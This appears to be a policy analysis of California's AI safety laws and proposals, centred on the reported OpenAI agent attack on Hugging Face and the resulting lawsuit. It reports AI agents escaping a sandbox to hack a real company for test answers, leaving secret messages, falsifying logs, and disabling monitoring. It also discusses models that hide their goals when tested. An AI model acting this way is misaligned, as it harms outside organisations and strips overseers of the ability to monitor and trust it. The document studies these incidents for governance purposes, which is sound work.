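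OpenAI allowed two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the attack. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report contains much information about what the agents did, but it could not establish whether OpenAI had followed its protocol.

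### Whether SB 53 required a report

California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents under SB 53. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He was clearly correct about three of the law's four kinds of incident.

| Kind of critical safety incident | Does the attack qualify? |
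|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or modification of them, that results in death or injury | No. There are no reports of stolen or altered weights, or of anyone being hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No. The attack was the right kind of conduct, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but no reported damage comes near $1 billion |
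| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably |

Deception is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on physical harm or enormous damage. Mission Local reported that the agents left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs, which is evidence of deception. False logs could help a model evade its developer's monitoring.

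The attack began during a test, and KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because SB 53 excludes deception only if it happens in a test designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test also invites deception, since hackers routinely hide their tracks. But it had asked the models to attack targets inside the sandbox, not to mislead its own staff or attack another company.

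It is harder to say whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on a real company, and OpenAI learned of it only days later, from Hugging Face. A similar attack on a hospital network or a power company could be far worse. On the other hand, the agents seem to have attacked only to get the answers to a test, and they did limited damage. OpenAI could argue that the attack exposed a badly built sandbox and did not show that its models were more dangerous than people had thought. The law doesn't specify a baseline for measuring the increase in risk.

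So there is a reasonable case that OpenAI should have reported the attack. Snow testified more than two weeks before OpenAI published its report on 26 August, and before METR and Redwood published theirs, so the office may not have known about the falsified logs. The office later told Mission Local, correctly, that the legislature did not mean SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies, but that doesn't explain why this incident fell outside the provision on deception.

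A later discovery may fit that provision better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If that happened during ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply. OpenAI would still have to report it to the state only if the agents had used deception and shown the required increase in risk. The public may not find out whether OpenAI made a report, because SB 53 does not require the company to make it public.

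Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. The incidents reportable under SB 1047 included a model acting on its own without a user's request, even if nobody was hurt.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Incident reports are one of the few ways for officials to find out, but the reporting rule, as the emergency office read it, provided no information in this case.

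### Whether the models had reached the Critical level

The Preparedness Framework's highest level for cybersecurity is Critical. According to Nolan, a model reaches it if it can independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out an entirely new strategy for attacking a well-defended target when given only a general goal. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

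Several experts thought the Hugging Face attack showed that the models had already reached the Critical threshold. Johnston thought this followed from a plain reading of the framework, since the models had worked independently over a weekend and tried different routes into Hugging Face. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed the designation, and whether it would have safeguards that met the Critical standard before going further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, argued that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

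The definition leaves room to disagree. The description based on many systems requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. One successful attack also doesn't show that a model could break into many well-defended systems. The description based on a new strategy fits the attack better, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But OpenAI could dispute that Hugging Face was well defended or that the strategy was entirely new.

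I doubt an outsider could settle this from public information alone, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to let outsiders investigate.

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models met the Critical definition. A spokesperson called the attack unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review that would involve external advisers and be overseen by the company's Safety and Security Committee.

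### The pause on Astra

Two weeks later OpenAI applied the Critical threshold to a different model, Astra, which it had not yet released. On 7 August, Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra and was slowing its work on the model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some internal work while introducing stricter safeguards, and delayed Astra's wider release.

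On 18 August, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which discussed the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as separate developments. OpenAI therefore acknowledged that Astra might be Critical without conceding that the models behind the attack had been. The post described work on more secure research environments, closer monitoring of models' written reasoning, and alignment. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI was also pausing some frontier training and rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

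By the beginning of September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*. OpenAI still planned to release the model broadly soon, but with its strongest cyber capabilities available only to a limited group of testers, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.

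The framework did influence OpenAI's actions. The company slowed down when it could not rule out the danger but had not yet confirmed it, and it probably lost time against its competitors as a result. But it paused only some work, which is less than halting development. OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to halt in early August, when it had only preliminary evidence, and that it had specified the necessary safeguards by September.

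That argument would be hard to refute, because OpenAI promised to halt development only until it has "specified" suitable standards. Read literally, the promise lets OpenAI resume once it has written the standards, even if it hasn't yet met them. Calvin evidently understood the promise to require working safeguards. OpenAI also decides what a Critical standard contains, so it controls both when the halt begins and when it ends.

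### California's lawsuit

In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, and on 16 November he sued both the company (OpenAI Group PBC) and its nonprofit parent (the OpenAI Foundation). The allegations below are the state's, and no court has ruled on them.

California Attorney General Bonta argues in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, removed their safeguards for testing, and ran them in an environment with exploitable flaws. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

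Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. According to the complaint, the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The complaint's opening paragraphs don't identify those policies, which might include the Preparedness Framework or only internal security rules.

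The state is also concerned about other incidents. OpenAI allegedly told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. How badly the undisclosed incidents reflect on OpenAI depends on how serious they were, and the company allegedly refused to give the details that would show this.

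OpenAI has so far defended itself in statements to the press. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that since July it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying and disclosing misalignment. OpenAI also says it has cooperated constructively with the Attorney General.

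These steps may persuade a judge that OpenAI needs less supervision in future. They do less to answer the claim that it misled people before the attack, because improving security in August doesn't change whether a statement made in June was true. The point about other labs may help OpenAI argue that nobody yet knows how to prevent such incidents. It may also help the state, since a problem the whole industry has identified is easier to foresee.

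### Whether the state relies on SB 53

The front page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, and news reports describe the same two grounds. Neither the front page nor the opening paragraphs cite SB 53, so it is not one of the suit's main legal grounds. The unfair competition claim could still rely on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices and the state can use it to sue over a violation of another statute without naming that statute on the front page.

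Bonta has not publicly explained the choice, but several reasons are likely. The state's emergency office had already testified that the attack was not reportable. OpenAI could argue that the Preparedness Framework was no longer the document SB 53 required it to follow. And SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, whereas Bonta mainly wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices.

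The older laws give him more ways to do this. He is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger to the public, repay money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the violations. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

Each defendant could be fined up to $2,500 per violation, so the total could be small or very large depending on how the court counts violations. If it treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe at most $400,000 between them. If it instead counted 100,000 customers who had each received a misleading statement, the maximum would be $500 million. These counts are only illustrations.

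### How consumer law can enforce a published protocol

The Unfair Competition Law covers fraudulent, unfair or unlawful practices, and each category can apply to a protocol differently.

- **Fraudulent practices:** the state needs to show that a company's statements were likely to deceive the public. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.
- **Unfair practices:** a court can consider the harm that a practice does and the company's reasons for it, even if the company made no promise.
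- **Unlawful practices:** the state can rely on a violation of another law, which might include SB 53's duty to follow a framework.

Suppose Larkfield publishes its limit of 10 harmful answers in 1,000, tells customers that every model meets it, and then releases a model that gives 30. California could sue over the statement to customers even if SB 53 did not exist. The state would not have to show that 10 was the right limit, because its case would rest on what Larkfield had presented as a fact about its product.

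This approach can cover promises that SB 53 probably doesn't. It applies to promises made in a voluntary policy, a blog post or an interview, as well as in the document a developer has named as its framework. It also applies to models and companies below SB 53's thresholds.

The same approach has worked for privacy policies, which companies also write themselves. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Google of breaking its own privacy promises when it launched Buzz, a social network. Google settled and agreed to outside privacy audits for 20 years. The following year it paid $22.5 million over a charge that it had violated the settlement. A settlement with an AI developer could also require outside audits, which SB 53 does not require.

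But deception law has the same weakness as SB 53 when a promise is vague. Larkfield's competitor Pennmoor promises "appropriate" filtering, and the state would struggle to prove that promise false. Pennmoor could also say that it "aims" to block harmful answers, which is a statement about its intentions.

Claims of unfairness and public nuisance are harder to avoid through careful drafting, because they concern what the company did. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a community shares, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. Pennmoor could face the same claim whatever its protocol promised. The protocol might still serve as evidence, since a company that has publicly described a danger can hardly argue that it didn't know about it.

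The outcome of these claims is uncertain because a judge would have to decide how carefully a company must test a new kind of technology, with few earlier cases to follow. Some critics of SB 1047 raised a similar objection to its duty of reasonable care in 2024. California's legislature left that duty out of SB 53, but in its lawsuit the state is now asking a court to answer much the same question under older and broader laws.

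### The advocacy groups and the federal inquiry

Four advocacy groups, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, had filed a broader suit in the same court on 12 November, four days before the state did. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies as defendants, as well as OpenAI.

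They rely on the Unfair Competition Law and ask for court orders, not penalties. Besides the Hugging Face attack, they describe incidents in which AI agents allegedly tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, entered an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. Some of these incidents involved Anthropic's models, which supports OpenAI's point that it is not the only developer with this problem.

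The groups' opening argument relies more on the companies' own warnings than on broken promises. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and a company filing stating that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The groups argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm and no reliable way to control their systems. If a court accepted this argument, a company could lose even if it had followed its protocol perfectly.

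That would be a much larger step than enforcing a published promise. It could also discourage companies from being candid about risks, which SB 53 is meant to encourage. The groups face an obstacle that the state doesn't, because private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property as a result of the practice.

The FTC is using similar federal powers over unfair and deceptive practices. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026), and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could be costly and could change how it designs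 its models. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

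## Proposals for state-set standards and outside verification, late 2026

The attack on Hugging Face persuaded many officials in California that SB 53 left too much to developers. In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state set minimum safety standards. On 7 December legislators introduced two bills, AB 1 and SB 27, that would take several important decisions away from the companies. Researchers at two think tanks still defended flexible protocols that autumn, though one group supported them only with outside checks.

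### The case for keeping flexibility

*Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and colleagues from GovAI and other institutions, starts from an "evidence dilemma." If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. A flexible law can help because developers publish their frameworks and test results and report incidents, and lawmakers use this evidence to write better rules.

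The Carnegie report treats SB 53 as a first step. It recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation, make sure serious incidents are reported to the state, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research completely.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. In May, when the White House was reportedly considering requiring government approval of new models, Lyons (2026) warned in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that this would do little for security and would harm innovation and competition.

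AI changes quickly, which is a good reason not to write a filter's failure rate into a statute, though a legislature can let an agency update such numbers. The speed of change is a weaker reason to let developers decide how quickly to report an incident or who audits them, because good answers to those questions don't change with every new model.

The argument from evidence depends on how much evidence the law produces, and SB 53 produced disappointingly little in its first year. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a summary of AB 1, points out that it is unclear whether any incident that year met the law's reporting threshold. Much of what the public knows about recent losses of control comes from companies' voluntary disclosures.

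The Carnegie report lists several choices that California has to make early, including which companies to cover, how to sort through incident reports, and how detailed frameworks should be. Verification seems to require at least enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company did what it promised. An outsider could check Larkfield's limit of 10 harmful answers in 1,000, but not Pennmoor's "appropriate" filtering. Detail beyond that minimum creates extra work, since a developer that names every test in its framework has to amend the document each time it finds a better one.

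Some of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the issue. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the group that first proposed "trust but verify", now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the advisers, is at OpenAI. Another writer has joined the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports. The report discloses all these moves.

### The case for state minimums

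In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that convened four experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. He published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency, which wrote them after consulting the experts, proposed that "the state, not companies themselves" should set baseline standards for all AI companies. Independent testers would examine models during training, development and deployment. Companies would also have to report more incidents and have a verified way to shut down their models.

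The agency also wants the state to have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement. Its plan is stricter on shutdowns than the vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the Attorney General to ask a court to order one.

Newsom asked Congress to adopt the plan or at least treat it as a minimum, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

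Anthropic had also moved towards fixed rules, which it had considered premature in 2024. In a June 2026 essay, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), its chief executive, Amodei, proposed rules like those for aircraft. He wanted qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government would block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

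Under SB 53, a company that promises less faces less legal risk, and a state minimum would solve that problem. Suppose the state allowed no more than 20 harmful answers in 1,000. Pennmoor would have to meet that limit whatever it promised in its framework. If Larkfield replaced its own limit with a vague one, it would gain only the leeway between 10 and 20.

But the state would have to set the test as well as the limit. If Larkfield wrote its own 1,000 requests, its filter might let 8 through, while a more skilled team might get 60 useful answers from the same model. Officials would need either a standard set of requests, which developers could train their filters to recognise, or testers skilled enough to keep inventing new ones. Flexible protocols leave this work to the companies, which is easier for a state without expert staff.

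### OpenAI's request for stricter duties

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as models breaking into computer systems. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

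These duties would fill a gap in SB 53, which requires a company to describe how it manages the risk of internal use but doesn't require it to monitor a model while testing it. OpenAI's request also served its own interests, since the company said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a legal duty would impose similar burdens on its competitors.

Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" around established companies, because smaller developers would have to pay for staff, monitoring technology and review committees. OpenAI had made much the same point to Newsom a year earlier: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Kimura still thought the protections might be necessary.

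How much the rules favour large firms depends mostly on which companies they cover. The Government Operations Agency's baseline would apply to all AI companies, so Kimura's objection has some force there. The strongest duties in AB 1 apply only to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, and the main limits in SB 27 start at $1 billion. A start-up would be exempt from these until it reached the thresholds, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to comply immediately. In *RTFB*, an analysis of the two bills, Mowshowitz (2026) expects critics to call them regulatory capture and replies that the bills would put those three companies at a disadvantage.

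### Auditors and verification organisations

California passed two laws in 2026 to make reviewers available who could check developers' claims. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety and risk. Governor Newsom's executive order told state agencies to implement both laws quickly.

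The version of SB 813 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2026 would set up a state commission by 1 July 2027, which would publish two kinds of standard.

| | Minimum compliance standard | Advanced safety standard |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor asks | Does the system meet the requirements of state law? | Is the system substantially safer than the law requires? |
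| Who assesses it | AI auditors | Auditors with proven expertise, designated as independent verification organisations |
| What it might mean for Larkfield | Did the company keep its published limit of 10? | Is a limit of 10 low enough, given how people might misuse the model? |

Illinois's compulsory audit covers only compliance, so it does not address the second question for Larkfield. An assessor using the advanced standard would judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate and whether the remaining risk is appropriate, given how likely and how severe the harm could be. The assessor could therefore criticise a protocol that the company followed faithfully but that was too lax.

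The July text did not require any developer to hire an auditor, and a company would not be liable merely for falling short of a standard. An advanced assessment would mainly help a company that wanted to prove its safety to customers or insurers. The commission could suspend or remove an auditor for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or poor records, which would give auditors a reason to be careful even when the developer pays them.

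The commission's seven members would include two people from AI businesses, one academic expert in AI safety, and representatives of civil society and workers. The Attorney General and the president of the state accountancy board, or their delegates, would fill the remaining seats. Accountants know a good deal about independence and record-keeping, but not about how to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers.

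In October, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reported that California and dozens of countries wanted compulsory AI audits while lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls. One pitfall is a shortage of auditors. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that no independent private market for this work exists yet. It proposes that government do the checking first and gradually transfer the work to approved private firms, keeping the power to step in if they fail.

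### AB 1: evaluators inside the companies

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would amend and rename SB 53. Bauer-Kahan wrote the bill, and Attorney General Rob Bonta is among its sponsors. Mowshowitz notes that it would lower the threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 computing operations to 10^25. The new threshold would match Europe's and cover many models that SB 53 misses, probably including most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

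AB 1 also changes SB 53's test for a large frontier developer from annual revenue of more than $500 million to annual spending of more than $100 million on frontier research and development. A well-funded laboratory with a dangerous model but no product to sell yet would therefore have the full duties that it avoids under SB 53.

The bill's most important addition is state-assigned evaluators embedded in each large frontier developer. A company could not choose a lenient evaluator, as it can with Illinois's auditors. But having evaluators on site is not enough if they can't judge a safety plan, as many American meat inspectors can't. California would have to find evaluators who understand frontier models well enough to challenge the people who build them, and it would compete for these evaluators with companies that pay very high salaries.

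Developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as release. They would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours instead of 15 days, and within one hour instead of 24 if lives were at imminent risk. The definition of an incident would also widen, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan intends it to cover the losses of control of summer 2026. The California Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

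The bill's official summary mentions "substantive requirements" but no state-set capability threshold, limit on a filter's failures, or requirement that officials approve a framework the way the British regulator must approve an oil platform's safety case. Larkfield would therefore probably still write its own limits, but an evaluator it had not chosen could watch how it applied them.

### SB 27: limits on the pace of research

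State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, goes much further. It concerns how fast a company develops new models, which developers' protocols have mostly left to the developers' own judgement. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain the two main limits it would impose from 1 April 2027. They work at the AI Futures Project, support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, but they describe the bill's weaknesses in detail.

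The first limit caps the share of computing power a company may use for frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. It applies to "very large frontier developers", which have spent more than $1 billion on this work in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations. The bill does not yet specify the percentage.

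Suppose the cap were 40%, and a company used 60 units of computing power for research and 40 for serving customers. To comply, it could move 20 units from research to customers, or it could keep all 60 and buy 50 more units for its customers, since 60 is 40% of 150. A percentage cap therefore restrains a company with growing sales less than one with few customers.

The second limit is a waiting period. For a set time after a company last changes a new model's weights, it could not use the model to automate frontier AI research, though it could sell the model, evaluate it and use it for safety work. The bill leaves the length blank. If the period were three months and Larkfield finished a model on 1 June, it could sell the model that day but could not use it to automate frontier research until 1 September. Any further training would restart the wait, so Larkfield would have to leave a version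 unchanged for three months before using it this way.

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who is generally cautious about new regulation, doubts that a ban on recursive self-improvement could work without a clear definition, and asks whether it would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline. SB 27 partly answers this objection by restricting computing power and the use of new models instead. These are easier to define than self-improvement but not perfectly clear, and Lifland and colleagues find the waiting period somewhat vague.

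Their main worry is that the limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations. With better training methods, a new model below that threshold may already outperform the older, larger models that a company could use after a waiting period, so the company could automate its research with small models. A start-up could also do the research with a large developer's newest model, without waiting, and the results might then reach the developer.

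Developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power, but independent verification would begin only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit the figures. Each developer could also choose how to count its operations, and so could understate the share used for research. The state would set the limit, but developers would describe their own compliance, as they do under SB 53.

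The penalties would be heavier than SB 53's. The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, for each day of each violation. Counting by the day would also settle how to count a violation that lasts more than one day, which SB 53 leaves open.

Together, the two bills would transfer these decisions:

| Decision | SB 53 | The new bills |
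|---|---|---|
| Which outsiders examine the developer's work | The developer, which may choose nobody | The state assigns evaluators (AB 1) |
| Whether to stop a model in an emergency | The developer | The emergency office can order it (AB 1) |
| How much computing power goes to frontier research | The developer | The law sets a maximum share (SB 27) |
| How much goes to safety | The developer | The emergency office can set a minimum (SB 27) |
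| How soon a new model can help to build the next | The developer | The law sets a waiting period (SB 27) |
| Capability thresholds and limits for safeguards | The developer | Probably still the developer |

The state would therefore control the speed of development more than the content of safety plans. That may be sensible, because officials can count computing operations and days more easily than they can judge a test of a model's biological weapons risk. But a waiting period helps only if the company uses the time to test the model properly. Lifland and colleagues hope that SB 27 might provide an extra year or so for safety research and for national and international agreements, though they call that estimate quite optimistic.

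Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind welcomed the bills publicly, in a personal capacity. The record of earlier bills is less encouraging. The strictest proposals failed, and the ones that became law mostly mirrored what companies already did, as CSIS found. Mowshowitz expects AB 1 to pass in a similar form. He also supports SB 27, although he wrote that a year earlier, worries about poor implementation would have kept him from supporting such a bill.

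### A federal draft that would override the states

Congress could make much of this irrelevant. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create federal rules and, for three years after enactment, override state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December, and Newsweek notes that it could conflict with some of California's new proposals for testing and controlling development. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's own blueprint for a federal framework, published at about the same time as the draft.

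The effect on a flexible protocol would depend on what replaced the state laws. If the federal law also required developers to follow their published rules, Larkfield would still have to keep its limit of 10, but would answer to one regulator instead of several. If the federal law required less, the limit might become a voluntary promise again. General laws against deceptive business practices would probably survive because they don't specifically regulate AI models. In that case, California could still sue a company that misled its customers about its protocol.

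ARI argues that a weak federal law should not override any state's frontier AI rules, and that even a strong one should override them only narrowly. The White House has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. In October, it released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with several leading companies. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the commitment as a path towards self-regulation but pointed to questions it leaves unanswered.

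### What METR could establish about Anthropic

Most of these proposals assume that an outsider with enough access can find out whether a developer's safety claims are true. Some companies already let outsiders check such claims. On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

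METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

This reasoning matters more for a protocol than the agreement does. If a company's models are safe because they are not yet capable of much harm, the company has to establish their safety again with each improvement. Working safeguards would let it release a stronger model with some confidence, as long as they still work on that model.

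METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report. These led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. In November, METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

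Both redactions may have been justified, but they mean that the public has to trust METR much as it previously had to trust Anthropic. METR is at least a better judge of Anthropic than Anthropic itself, as long as METR can publish unwelcome conclusions. Anthropic's proposed law would protect that freedom. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the law would give evaluators the unredacted risk report and access to the most capable models, and would let them publish criticism of the report and of the company's conduct during the review. Unlike AB 1, under which the state would assign an evaluator, the proposal would let each developer choose its own.

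### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot by talking to a company's staff. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI accused the researchers of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

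The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't yet judge which account is right because OpenAI has not publicly shown what information the three shared. A company has good reasons to control its secrets, even after inviting in an evaluator. But whatever the company intended, employees will tell an evaluator less if they don't know which conversations with it might get them fired.

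SB 53's special protections for whistleblowers don't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. Talking to a state-assigned evaluator under AB 1 might be safer, depending on how the final text protects whistleblowers.

### What tests can't prove

Even an evaluator with willing sources and full access to a model might be unable to answer the most important questions. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that regulators expect tests to prove things that tests can't prove.

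Their argument concerns claims that something is absent. Suppose Larkfield has two models. One is honest, and the other has a hidden goal but behaves well whenever it detects a test. Both pass all 1,000 tests of honesty, and another 1,000 would not separate them. Tests can, however, support a claim about how often a filter fails. If a filter blocked all of 1,000 harmful requests, a statistician could say with 95% confidence that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. That calculation assumes that the tests resembled real requests, which is not true for a model that can recognise tests.

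Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't logically support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They rank access to a model on five levels, from seeing only its behaviour to being embedded with state power. The "audit gap" is the difference between the access a law's claims require and the access independent evaluators usually get. They judge that structured access agreements could close this gap for Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, but that the access needed for SB 53 is not yet available at any scale.

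Seth and Sankarapu also want evaluators to look inside models. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if 100 of 100,000 answers were deceptive, the probes would correctly flag 95 to 99 answers and wrongly flag about 1,000. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods are not yet mature enough to be relied on alone, and propose adding them to voluntary testing agreements before anyone makes them compulsory.

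The argument about hidden goals is hard to fault, but it is less damaging to SB 53 than the paper's title implies. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its procedures and follow them, not to prove that a model has no hidden goals, and an auditor can check much of this compliance from records. The paper also lists civil penalties among the provisions of SB 1047 that SB 53 dropped, although SB 53 has penalties of its own. Its ratings are based on the access that evaluators usually had in 2024 and 2025, so they may understate what METR and others could see by late 2026.

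A regulator also doesn't need proof that a danger is absent. Britain, for example, requires oil companies to reduce the risks on their platforms as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI developer that can't rule out that its model has a hidden goal can still limit what the model has access to, monitor it with other systems and keep people ready to shut it down. Evaluators can test each of these safeguards by acting as a hostile model, although a real one might find a method they hadn't thought of.

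The objection is stronger against conclusions like METR's. METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but a model that hides its goals might also hide its abilities. Tests can show that a dangerous ability is present much more reliably than that it is absent.

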